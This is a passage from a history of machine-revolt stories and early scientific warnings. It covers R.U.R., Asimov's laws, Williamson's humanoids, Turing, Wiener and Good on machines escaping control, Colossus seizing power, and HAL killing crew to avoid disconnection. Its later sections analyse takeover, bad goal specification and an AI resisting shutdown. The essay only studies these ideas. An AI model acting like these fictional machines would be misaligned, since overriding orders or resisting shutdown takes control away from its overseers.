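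The Robots choose badly by that standard, because they keep a builder when they need a physiologist. A year later they have mined a billion tons of coal and set nine million spindles running day and night, and they have no room left for what they make. They were producing it for future generations, but there won't be any, because their machines turn out only shapeless lumps of flesh. Eight million Robots have died in the year, and within twenty years none will remain.

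The Robots offer Alquist the whole earth in exchange for the formula for making Robots. Busman was right about its value, but the Robots learned this only after killing everyone who might have sold it to them. Alquist tells them to find him some human beings, and they reply that they have searched the world and found none. Kinyon relates their position to Hegel's account of master and slave, in which a master needs someone alive to recognise him as master, but their simpler problem is that they have killed the people who knew how to make more of them. Stepney wonders why they cannot work out the process from the factory, which they had been running themselves, and Čapek offers no real answer.

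In the acting edition, the Robots demand that Alquist experiment on live bodies. He takes Radius into the dissecting room but comes straight out, unable to do it. In the Czech text, according to Kinyon, he goes through with it on Damon, a second Robot leader, who gave the order for the good of all Robots without expecting to be chosen. Damon asks why it should be him, goes anyway, and dies stammering that it is better to live. The English versions merge Damon with Radius, so one character has to be both a would-be tyrant and a volunteer.

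The acting edition also cuts an exchange in which the Robots tell Alquist that terror and pain have turned them into souls. They hear the voices of the people they killed, whom they call their fathers. The Robots therefore feel something like guilt in the Czech text, while in the acting edition they have only run out of spare parts. Alquist isn't always forgiving. In Štěpán Šimek's 2024 translation, which Issues in Science and Technology describes as unexpurgated, he tells them to go to hell and asks whether a human being is of use to them now.

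The play ends with two of Gall's Robots, Primus and a female Robot named Helena. Gall had named her after the human Helena and thought her lovely but stupid and no good for work. Alquist hears the two laughing and threatens to dissect her, then him, and each offers to die in the other's place. He sends them away together as Adam and Eve. They may not be able to have children, because a Robot has said earlier that the makers left them sterile, and nothing suggests that this has changed.

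Blackbird finds that both American editions of 1923 stop there, while an Oxford edition includes a long closing speech. In the Czech speech, Alquist reads from Genesis and asks what the great inventors ever discovered to compare with this couple's love. He says that only human beings have perished, and that houses and machines will fall to pieces but life will not perish. This makes the ending more hopeful, though not for humans. Kinyon notes the irony that the Genesis passage includes God's command to rule over every living thing, in a Czech verb that contains the word for "lord" that Radius had used. Čapek had doubts of his own, and wrote to his wife, Olga, that he had been unwell and had searched almost convulsively for some resolution in love.

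### Whose fault it was

While they wait to die, the managers argue about the cause. Gall first blames Europe for teaching Robots to fight. Alquist blames everyone in the room, including himself, for destroying mankind for profit and progress. Hallemeier blames only the Robots. Then Gall confesses to his experiment, and Helena says it was her idea.

Busman calculates that the few hundred Robots Gall changed are about one in every million, so he thinks the change was "of no consequence whatsoever." He blames the number of Robots instead. He says they were bound to become stronger than people sooner or later, and that the managers did all they could to make it happen faster. When Domin asks whether this is an accusation, Busman replies that demand, not the management, controlled the output.

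This argument has two problems. The large number of Robots explains how they could win but not why they would want to fight, and one agitator in a million may be enough if the others do as they are told. In Stepney's reading, the altered Robots, or perhaps Radius alone, have learned to hate, and the unaltered majority follows the handbill as it would follow any order. This fits the text well, since the handbill is addressed to workers whom young Rossum designed to obey, and many of them already had guns.

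The Robots' numbers are also less overwhelming than they sound. One altered Robot per million implies a few hundred million Robots. In the last act, eight million are dying each year and the stock will last about twenty years, which suggests a total of about 160 million. The world had nearly two billion people when Čapek wrote, so Hallemeier's claim that Robots outnumber humans by a thousand to one could be true only if most of humanity had already vanished. Čapek probably did not work out these figures, but they suggest that the Robots' control of weapons, ships and telegraphs mattered more than their numbers.

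Busman's remark about demand, the best-known excuse in the play, holds for the customers but not for the company. A manufacturer who refused to buy Robots would have gone bankrupt, and a government that refused would have faced its neighbours' Robot armies. But R.U.R. was the world's only supplier and guarded a secret formula, so no competitor could have taken over its orders if it had stopped selling. The shareholders might have dismissed the managers, but the managers had the manuscript in a strong-box in the house, and Helena ended production by burning it.

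Domin's own remedy seems even worse. Just before he reads the handbill, when he believes that the revolt has failed, he announces that the company will replace its single factory for Universal Robots with one in every country, making National Robots with different colours and languages. He says the managers will encourage misunderstandings, so that for ages to come every Robot will hate all Robots with a different factory mark, and humanity will be safe. Hallemeier toasts the hundred new factories, but Helena calls the plan dreadful.

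The plan to make Robots who share no language and loathe one another makes some sense, since a single handbill could hardly have roused them all to revolt. But Robots learn languages easily, as Sulla shows, so the barrier might not have lasted. More seriously, ordinary Robots hate nothing. The company would have had to give all of them a capacity for hatred, as Gall did with a few hundred, in the hope that they would direct it only at other Robots. The plan would also have preserved the national quarrels that led people to arm Robots in the first place.

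### A comedy in which everybody is right

Čapek explained the play in the London *Saturday Review* in July 1923, writing that the product of the human brain had escaped the control of human hands. "This is the comedy of science," he wrote (quoted in The MIT Press Reader). He described young Rossum, unlike the old inventor, as the modern scientist, who has no interest in metaphysics and wants only to manufacture.

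He also called the play a comedy of truth. In his account, Domin is right that technology frees people from hard labour, and Alquist is right that it demoralises them. Busman is right that only industry can supply modern needs, and Helena is right to fear all this machinery. Even the Robots seem to be right when they revolt. Čapek thought that modern conflicts mostly set one decent ideal against another, rather than truth against selfish error. He added that he had been more interested in people than in Robots.

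The text largely supports him. The play does contain malice, in Radius, who says he wants power over people. But that malice comes from a change humans made to the Robots, a step that Butler's argument lacked. A well-meaning woman asks for the change, and Gall, a scientist who loves her, makes it. By the time the malice appears, the market has put Robots into every workplace, governments have armed them, and births have stopped. Without Gall's change there would have been no massacre, but humanity would still have died out within a lifetime.

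Markets and war therefore caused more of the catastrophe than machine malice did, and good intentions caused much of the rest. The American workers who smashed Robots were early victims, and their revolt gave others an excuse to arm the Robots. Domin had six months' warning and used it to buy a boat, so although he meant well, he bears more of the blame than Čapek's even-handedness suggests.

Čapek could find something to say in favor of every character partly because the shareholders who refuse to limit production and the governments that want bigger Robot armies never appear on stage. Nobody speaks for them, and it is hard to see what ideal they would have claimed.

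## The robot in the press, on stage and in magazines, 1921 to 1950

Critics in New York began arguing in 1922 over what Čapek's Robots stood for, and most thought they represented factory workers. After debaters in London took up the question, Čapek replied in 1923 that people interested him more than Robots did. Ten years later, newspaper readers pictured a robot as a metal man that might take their jobs, and many had read that a robot had shot its inventor.

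### What the first audiences saw

The Theatre Guild opened *R.U.R.* at the Garrick Theatre in New York on 9 October 1922. The play ran until the following March, for more than 180 performances, according to *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012), a study of how the press and the unions received it. The American edition quoted only admirers, including Alexander Woollcott of the New York Herald, who called the play "murderous social satire" (Blackbird, *Producer's Note*, 2022). Other critics found the later acts dull and the closing love scene sugary. *Russians at Large* (Nevada State Journal, 1922) took Čapek for a Russian and said the inventor in the play had gone into "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale."

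Strikes and the Russian Revolution were recent news, and reviewers wrote more about workers than about machines. John Corbin of the New York Times thought the true enemy of civilization was the mechanized human being, stunted in mind and sympathy. He compared the play to a 1922 bestseller by Lothrop Stoddard, who blamed revolutions on supposedly inferior people kept alive by charity. Higbie also quotes a Brooklyn reader, William Perlman, who took the play as a warning against giving workers libraries and community houses. Perlman thought Russian workers had got rid of their educated class and were now starving because they could not reproduce the tools they lived by. Robert Parker of The Independent agreed that the Robots were the proletariat but found their sterility unconvincing, because he was alarmed by how fast the real proletariat multiplied.

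Union and radical papers also read the Robots as workers, but took their side. Rosa Knuuti, writing for the Industrial Workers of the World, explained that the "people" whom the Robots kill are the ruling class. *Labor Age* liked the warning to capitalism but complained that Čapek had barely tried to say how workers should govern once they had won.

Victor Olander, an Illinois union official, made the play a central part of his convention speeches. He compared Rossum's secret formula to the trade skills that employers were keeping from their workers. He also pointed out how expensive a human worker is to produce. Two migrants have to cross the Atlantic, find jobs, meet, marry, and feed and school a child for years. Olander argued that an employer who pays only enough to keep a worker alive contributes nothing to that cost and is turning people into robots.

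Radius gives his own explanation. He tells Alquist that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human, and adds, "Read history." He learned this in the library where Helena had put him, so the text gives some support to Perlman's complaint about libraries, though the complaint is weak.

In London, the reviewer in The Spectator's *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923) enjoyed the play as melodrama but thought little of its ideas. The reviewer's best objection was that Helena could not have destroyed the formula by burning a manuscript, because a firm that makes Robots by the hundred thousand would need at least a hundred printed copies. The reviewer added that nobody would believe a tragedy in which Henry Ford lost the formula for his motors.

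On 21 June 1923, the writer G. K. Chesterton, the naval officer and Member of Parliament Joseph Kenworthy and the playwright Bernard Shaw debated the play's meaning before a full house at the same theatre. The Spectator (1923) reported that Chesterton took it to be about industry and capitalism. He said that the Victorian free-traders Richard Cobden and John Bright had started their country on a process without knowing where it would lead. It might end with a "super-Robot" who produced exactly what he liked and starved out everybody else, until the people rose and removed him. In this version the rebels are human, and the robot is more like a monopolist than a worker. Kenworthy saw a lesson about the madness of war and the need for internationalism, and cited the managers' attempt to break up the Robots' unity.

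The magazine's notice leaves out Shaw's speech. A California newspaper of 7 August, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Part-Time Robot (1923)*, quotes him as wanting to be a Robot for two hours a day and Bernard Shaw for the rest. He would turn a wheel and think about his next play. The timing suggests he said this at the debate, though the newspaper does not give the location. Shaw treats being a robot as drudgery that everyone could share, which would leave no need for a separate class of Robots, human or artificial.

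### From flesh to metal

The script encouraged people to think of the Robots as machines. In the acting edition, Čapek has most of them move "with absolute mechanical precision," and Domin says making them is the same thing as making a gasoline motor. But the first New York cast wore plain uniforms and angular haircuts. By 1929, a New York production had given the Robots riveted helmets, and the cast of the BBC's 1938 television version wore metallic helmets and shoulder pads. In 1924, Čapek was still describing robots as humans capable of work but not of thought, in a London *Evening Standard* article cited by the Orwell Society.

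Fritz Lang's German film *Metropolis* (1927) contains the most famous metal robot of the period. An inventor, Rotwang, builds it in the shape of a woman. Joh Fredersen, who rules the city, orders him to give it the face of Maria, a preacher whom the workers trust. Fredersen wants it to discredit her and provoke the workers into violence, so that he has an excuse to use force. But Rotwang hates Fredersen and uses the robot to ruin him. The robot incites the workers to wreck the machines, which floods their homes. The workers then burn the robot at the stake.

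A New York Times reviewer wrote that the film contained a sermon on capital and labor, "an R.U.R. idea" and something of *Frankenstein*. But the robot does what its maker wants throughout, and only humans rebel. The film is about powerful men who use a machine against other people.

Meanwhile, engineers and showmen were building robots for exhibition. In 1927 the American electrical company Westinghouse introduced Televox, a switching device that responded to sound. The New York Times called it an "Electrical Man." In January 1929 a British showman brought a metal figure called Eric to New York. It could stand, sit and answer questions, and had "R.U.R." across its chest.

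Westinghouse built six mechanical men and women between 1927 and 1939 and showed them at fairs, clubs and department stores. Abnet (2020), in *The American Robot*, argues that they did more than any other device to popularise the word "robot", although the company mostly avoided it. Newspapers did use the word, and their readers came to associate it with these machines rather than with Čapek's creatures. The company wanted to calm people who had begun to distrust machinery, so its metal men smoked cigarettes and told jokes.

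Unions also used robots to frighten people. Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011) recounts that in 1930 the American Federation of Musicians spent more than $500,000 on a campaign against recorded music in cinemas, with newspaper advertisements that showed menacing robots. Unemployment in the United States reached nearly 25 percent by 1933. That year the New York Times remarked that the word "robot", which had once meant men reduced to machines, now meant machines raised almost to the level of humanity.

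Higbie regrets the change because the rebellious worker dropped out of the story. He attributes it partly to labor writers, who refuted the picture of workers as a mindless horde, and partly to the power of capital over how people imagined industrial life. Both may have contributed, but another, simpler reason is that nobody could make artificial flesh, while anyone with sheet metal, a motor and some showmanship could put a robot on a stage and have it photographed.

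### Did Alpha shoot its inventor?

In September 1932, American newspapers reported that a robot had attacked its maker. Harry May, a British inventor, was demonstrating Alpha, a two-ton metal man that could fire a pistol. According to the story in Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)*, May put the gun in Alpha's hand and walked across the room to set up a target. The robot rose without being told to, stepped forward and, ignoring May's orders to stop, fired, shattering the bones in May's hand. It then obeyed an order to sit down. While a doctor treated him, May supposedly said he had always felt that Alpha would turn on him some day.

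The incident seems to have been a minor accident. The gun went off while May was loading it or placing it in the robot's hand, and the discharge burned him. Gizmodo found this version in only one newspaper, which still ran it under a headline about the robot shooting its maker.

One report is thin evidence, but the known facts about Alpha make the dramatic version very hard to believe. When May showed the robot at Macy's department store in New York in 1934, it sat with its feet bolted to the floor, according to Time's *Science*. David Buckley's *Alpha* (2013), a page in his history of early robots, concludes that a hidden assistant almost certainly worked it, despite May's claims about its circuits. The robot also held a revolver at Macy's, so May evidently didn't think the shooting story would hurt his business.

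At least two newspapers probably printed the same syndicated column about the event. On 27 September the Ruston Daily Leader in Louisiana ran an editorial, "Our Dread of Robots," which compared the event to *Frankenstein*. The next day a paper in Sandusky, Ohio, ran a similar piece by Bruce Catton, later a well-known Civil War historian. Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)* and Slate quote passages from the two papers that are almost word for word the same. Through syndication, the claim that a robot had shot its master could reach many towns without any local editor checking it.

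### Čapek's protest

On 9 June 1935 Čapek published a protest in the Czech newspaper *Lidové noviny*, writing about himself in the third person. He had put up with robots that told the time and flew aeroplanes, but he objected when he heard about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots, driven by electromagnetic waves, trample the world underfoot.

Čapek refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. He thought that believing this either overrated mechanics unforgivably or insulted life. He had imagined his Robots as made of a new organic substance that could carry life. Even so, he wrote, that life is fulfilled only when they acquire souls, which he admitted took considerable inaccuracy and mysticism. He had meant their rebellion as a protest against the mechanical superstition of the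 age, but people had come to see them as machines, and he claimed defeat as the one honor nobody could deny him.

Čapek thought a revolt of the machines impossible, though he is the writer people most often credit with predicting one. But his reasons depend on a view of life that the play doesn't need. Equally cheap and capable metal robots would have put the same people out of work, and metal soldiers could have killed the same civilians. The robots' organic substance matters chiefly to the love story at the end.

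### Robots as slaves

Some scholars see stories of robot revolt as retellings of an older story about slaves. In her chapter *Enslaved Minds*, Kanta Dihal interprets *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels in light of the long history of slave revolts. Dihal argues that a machine that supplies only physical strength raises no moral difficulty, but that one with mental faculties does, and that it might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were.

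The play offers good evidence for this. The word "robot" comes from a word for forced labour, and Domin talks of mechanical slaves. In the opening scene, he dictates a business letter refusing compensation for Robots damaged at sea, because the customer's ship was unsuitable for transporting them, and calls them "spoiled freight." A few minutes later, Helena says that her town council bought some Robots, then corrects herself and says it engaged them. Domin replies, "Robots are bought and sold."

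American companies compared machines to slaves more openly. A 1926 General Electric advertisement headed "Slaves" showed a dark-skinned man under a heavy load and told readers that electric motors were America's slaves. In 1930 Westinghouse engineers built Rastus, a robot with black rubber skin and overalls, named after a character from minstrel shows. Abnet describes how an engineer used a bow to fire a beam of light at the robot, triggering a photoelectric cell that knocked an apple off its head, and then made the robot bow. The Chicago Daily Tribune reported that the engineer had told his audience about "new slaves," and it praised electrons as dependable and exactly alike.

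Abnet concludes that the robot has mainly been a fantasy of slavery that appealed to white men of the middle and upper classes. In a passage quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, he says that the most common robot story in American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s showed white men regaining authority over their robots. In *Robotic History* (2024), a review of Abnet's book, Kramer accepts much of this thesis but finds that Abnet applies it rather mechanically. Kramer wanted more about people who used robots to express dissent, such as the Black dancers who created the robot dance in the 1970s.

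The reading fits American advertising better than it fits Čapek's play. The word *robota* is associated with serfdom, and the reviewers of 1922 wrote mostly about class, though Corbin's use of Stoddard brought in race as well. It is also hard to treat the Robots as wronged, because young Rossum removed the wishes that an owner overrides in a human slave. That may be worse than overriding them, or it may mean there is no one to wrong, and the play offers little basis for deciding until Gall begins his experiments. The rebels also do not demand what freed slaves usually wanted, since their handbill orders them straight back to work.

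Explaining why people enjoy a story cannot show whether the danger in it is real. A slave-owning society may well have dreaded revolt partly from a bad conscience, and some of that dread may have passed into robot stories, but whether a machine could escape its owner's control depends on how the machine works. The fear of competition in *Erewhon* and the fear in Forster's story of a breakdown that nobody can repair do not require seeing the machine as a slave.

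### Asimov's Three Laws

Isaac Asimov, an American writer who began publishing robot stories in 1940, was bored with stories in which creations destroyed their creators. He called the expectation that they must do so the "Frankenstein complex," a phrase a character uses in his story "Little Lost Robot" (1947). He thought of robots as engineering products, and later pointed out that people add safeguards to what they make, such as hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. According to EBSCO's summary of "Robbie," his first robot story, the humans distrust a robot nursemaid until it saves their daughter's life.

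The safeguard he proposed was a set of rules built into every robot's brain. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, stated them explicitly for the first time. In the wording that Shmoop's *I, Robot "Runaround" Summary* quotes, they amount to this:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
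3. It must protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the first two.

In "Runaround," two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun. They send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Hours later they find him circling the pool, talking nonsense as if he were drunk.

Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. Speedy was expensive, so his makers strengthened the Third Law to protect their investment. A gas near the pool can damage him, and the Third Law pushes him away harder as he gets closer. At some distance from the pool the push equals the pull, and whenever he moves nearer or farther, the stronger law returns him to that distance. Every point at that distance is equally good, so he circles the pool.

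The engineers first try to drive Speedy home by adding chemicals that produce more of the gas. This strengthens his drive to protect himself, but he is still compelled to obey the order, so he only settles into a new balance between the two. Powell then walks out into heat that would kill him. The First Law outweighs the other two, and Speedy carries him to safety. Afterwards the engineers send Speedy to a different pool, this time with an emphatic order.

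The laws are written as a strict ranking, so obeying orders (the Second Law) always comes before self-preservation (the Third). In the story, their strength varies, and a strong Third Law can balance a weak Second Law. A strict ranking might not have helped, since Speedy could have walked into the gas and broken down before bringing anything back. The engineers never told him that their lives depended on the selenium. If they had, the First Law would have sent him to the pool.

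Speedy has no wish to rebel, which was Asimov's point. But he endangers two people by following his instructions, and one of them has to risk his life to correct the fault. The laws also protect people only if manufacturers install them and do not alter them. The governments in *R.U.R.* would not have bought robot soldiers that obeyed the First Law. In "Little Lost Robot," some robots keep interrupting work by rescuing people from radiation that is not yet dangerous, so their owners order a batch without the First Law's clause about inaction.

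### Williamson's perfect servants

Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) has robots whose safeguards never fail. The humanoids, sleek black machines from the planet Wing IV, exist to serve and obey people and keep them from harm. Their inventor, Sledge, built them to stop people from destroying one another in war. They arrive in an ordinary American town and offer to do everything for everyone, starting with a free trial.

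The humanoids prevent people from hurting themselves in any way. They forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new," according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*. They will not let people drive or use sharp tools. They also count unhappiness as harm and treat it with drugs or brain surgery. Sledge and his landlord Underhill, who used to sell less capable robots, aim a beam at the machines' headquarters on Wing IV, but it fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes with no memory of his former life and says he is happy. They drive Underhill home, and he sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

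In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when people had begun to worry about the atomic bomb. He also traced part of it to his own childhood.

The humanoids' directive closely resembles Asimov's First and Second Laws. Asimov's robots usually leave people alone because they respond to immediate physical danger, but Williamson's take the duty to prevent harm literally, so they interfere. The directive also tells them to obey, but they disregard any order that might lead to someone getting hurt, as almost any order might. They protect happiness too, which makes matters worse because they can supply it by surgery. Sledge feared that somebody would use his machines for war, so he protected the directive from human interference, and he cannot correct his mistake when he sees it.

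## Computers that take control, in fiction and in scientists' warnings, 1950 to 1984

Before 1950, most people who worried in print about intelligent machines were novelists, playwrights and journalists. After the Second World War, some mathematicians who knew the new electronic computers best began to worry as well. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good each considered how machines might escape human control, and each referred to fiction in doing so. Novelists and film-makers turned from humanoid robots to computers. These fictional computers rarely needed to move to threaten people, because people had already connected them to missiles or the air supply.

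### Turing's appeal to Butler

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, argued that a machine could learn from experience and might one day think better than we do. He gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester, where he worked. Towards the end he supposed that such machines were possible and described what would follow:

1. Once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers."
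2. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.
3. People should therefore expect the machines at some stage "to take control, in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon.'"

The conclusion also requires that somebody give the machines power or be unable to withhold it, since clever people do not generally rule over less clever ones. *Erewhon* offers reasons why this might happen, in its passages on competition and dependence, but Turing did not say which he had in mind. He may also have been partly joking. He assured intellectuals who feared for their jobs that they would have plenty to do, trying to understand what the machines were saying.

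In another 1951 talk, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing said that people might keep control by "turning off the power at strategic moments." He thought that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." He does not seem to have considered that a machine cleverer than its operators might anticipate being turned off.

### Wiener and the granted wish

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained why an off switch might be no use. His paper, published in *Science*, was aimed at people who believed that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in. These people had dismissed Butler's prediction that "the machine might take over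 the control of mankind." Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, whereas the new ones also did some thinking and communicating. His argument has four steps:

1. Machines can outdo their designers. A checkers program could beat the man who wrote it after ten to twenty hours of play, because it kept adjusting how much weight it gave to different features of a position.
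2. Machines can work faster than people can follow, so we may understand what one is doing only long after it has finished.
3. A switch helps only somebody who knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he has no sense of his body's position.
4. People who cannot step in before the action is complete had therefore better be sure that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

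Wiener illustrated this with stories in which, as he put it, "the agencies of magic are literal-minded." In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," a boy gets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it, much as Pearl's golem floods the kitchen in Prague. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw," a man wishes for £200 on a talisman. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener also mentioned the genie in the *Arabian Nights* whom a fisherman lets out of a sealed vessel. This example doesn't fit, because the genie has vowed to kill whoever frees him, while the other two tales show that harm can happen without malice.

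Wiener's modern examples fit better. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also thought that armies might well use learning machines to decide when to fire their missiles. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

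The bottle factory is a weaker example than the war game because its owner had six months to look inside the warehouse and failed to do so through inattention. A missile exchange could be over before anyone had worked out what the machine's goal was.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that its conclusions follow entirely from the program and data people give it. Samuel was right that his program had no will, but neither does the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Samuel's argument answers the fear that a machine will rebel, but most of Wiener's paper is not about rebellion.

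Wiener did come close to predicting rebellion in a passage on slavery. He wrote that masters want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought many clever Greek slaves must have dominated less intelligent Roman owners, and that "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler" was coming nearer as machines grew more capable. The analogy is doubtful because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, while a machine may have only the wishes its makers gave it, deliberately or by accident.

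### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the war. He told Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that they had talked there about machine intelligence and automatic chess. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that this would set off an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. It might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race." He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings."

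Jack Williamson's humanoids aim to serve people, and they use that aim to justify brain surgery on anyone who is unhappy. I. J. Good may have meant something wiser by "serving," but it is hard to put that wiser aim into words.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument in the form that people still quote:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever."
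2. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones in turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it is docile enough to explain how people can stay in charge of it.

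"It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction," Good continued. "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this was much of an obstacle, since the machine could still improve itself gradually by adding new equipment.

The second step follows easily from the definition, but the third is less secure. Each improvement may be harder to make than the last, and if the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, progress will slow down instead of exploding. Better designs may also have to wait for new factories or long experiments, and intelligence can shorten those waits only so far. Good's argument therefore shows how an explosion could happen, but how fast it would happen depends on facts about engineering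 that he could not have known in 1965.

His proviso about docility has a different problem. People who do not yet know how to control the machine cannot be sure that its advice on how to do so is honest. They would already need a good deal of control over it to use that advice.

Good nevertheless began his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. More than thirty years later, in an autobiographical note of 1998, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction." The writer James Barrat published the note after Good's death.

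Although Good praised science fiction, he may not have got the idea from it. He told Banks that he was prompted to write the paper by the Perceptron, an early learning machine made of artificial nerve cells, and by a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, so they had come across his prediction, but they based their arguments on what they knew about real computers.

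### Colossus keeps the peace

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) could almost illustrate Wiener's war game. The American government hands its nuclear missiles to a computer called Colossus, on the theory that a machine cannot panic or lose its temper, and that no enemy will attack a country whose retaliation is automatic. The theory works only if nobody can tamper with the machine, so its designers seal it inside a mountain, with its own power supply and defences, and give themselves no way to switch it off.

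Colossus detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. The two governments grow alarmed at what the machines are exchanging and cut the line. The machines then launch missiles until the governments restore it. After that, the two computers act as one and rule the world by threatening to destroy cities.

The makers of Colossus wanted a machine that would prevent war and leave everything else as it was, but they gave it only the goal of preventing war. The surest way to do that is to control everyone who might start one, and Colossus has the weapons to do it. Nuclear deterrence already meant keeping the peace by threatening to kill millions of people, and Colossus uses the same method but extends the threat to its own side. In the 1970 film of the novel, it truthfully tells the world that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has done so.

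Colossus takes control at first because its goal was badly specified. It later develops ambitions that are harder to derive from its instructions, including plans for research and an expectation that people will come to love it. By then Jones seems to have wanted it to be a tyrant, though one could call these ambitions means to a stable peace.

Leaving out the switch made some sense. A spy or a traitor could use any switch that the president could, and an enemy who can disable the deterrent has no reason to fear it. Sledge put the humanoids' directive beyond human reach for a similar reason. Both inventors considered only how to keep enemies out, but any safeguard that does so completely will keep out its makers too.

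Jones probably called his fictional computer Colossus just to suggest something very large. Bletchley Park had a codebreaking computer of the same name, for which Good devised decision trees, but the British government kept it secret until the 1970s.

### Why HAL kills the crew

Stanley Kubrick directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and wrote it with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. In the film, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for the outer planets. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong and discuss disconnecting him. He then kills four of the five people on board, and the survivor, Bowman, shuts him down.

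Kubrick and Clarke explained this differently. In an interview in Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar*, Kubrick said that HAL broke down emotionally when faced with "evidence of his own fallibility," which HAL could not accept. He added that most advanced computer theorists thought a machine that learned from experience and was cleverer than people would inevitably develop emotions such as love, hate and envy. That is a very strong claim, because a machine might well learn to pursue or avoid things without feeling anything about them. The warnings of Turing, Wiener and Good did not depend on machines having emotions.

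In *2001*, the novel he wrote alongside the film, Clarke blames HAL's orders for his turning against the crew. HAL alone knows the real purpose of the mission. According to LitCharts' summary of a later chapter, he has to hide this purpose from Bowman and his colleague Poole, although he exists to handle information without error. The conflict causes him to make mistakes, which lead the astronauts to consider disconnecting him. HAL takes disconnection for death, because he has never slept and does not know that one can wake up again. He decides to remove the people causing the trouble, and does so, in Clarke's phrase, "without rancor."

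An earlier passage in Clarke helps explain the decision. If the astronauts failed to respond in an emergency and Earth did not reply, HAL was to take whatever measures he thought necessary to protect the ship and continue the mission. His superiors had thus already told him that the mission could go on without a crew, and they presumably saw no need to forbid him from causing the emergency himself.

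The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* finds the secrecy explanation in early drafts of the script and in the sequel, *2010*. The finished film also strongly hints at it. Just after disconnecting HAL, Bowman hears a recorded briefing in which an official says that, for security reasons, only HAL has known the mission's purpose. The two accounts can also work together, since impossible orders will cause a machine to make errors, which it will defend if it cannot admit them.

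Like Asimov's robot Speedy, HAL has conflicting instructions but no malice. He is more dangerous than Speedy, who only circles a pool, because he controls the astronauts' air. HAL could resist disconnection without fearing death, since he could not complete the mission if the astronauts turned him off. This is the most worrying cause of harm in these stories because a machine with almost any goal would have the same reason to stay on, even with better instructions about secrecy.

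The astronauts do better than Wiener would have expected, because they suspect HAL while there is still time to act. They go into a soundproof pod to discuss switching it off, but in the film HAL reads their lips through the window and learns of their plan.

### Who advised Kubrick

Two of the researchers behind these ideas had direct contact with the film. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, told Web of Stories in 2011 that Kubrick came to see him about computer graphics and then invited him to the studios in England. Kubrick wanted to play chess, but Minsky declined. Kubrick also asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky answered that their voices would be very good but they probably would not understand much of what they said. BBVA Foundation's *‘2001’ and artificial intelligence* (2018) also says that Kubrick approached Minsky for advice.

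Good's part is less clear. A *Dictionary of National Biography* entry reproduced by MacTutor says he advised Kubrick, and Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went to Hollywood to do so in 1967. Hollywood is probably wrong, since Kubrick made the film in England and Banks prints a photograph of Good at Borehamwood Studios, near London, during the film's production there. The year matters more, because Kubrick told Gelmis that he finished filming the actors in June 1966 and then worked mostly on special effects. Advice given in 1967 would have come too late to change much of what HAL does.

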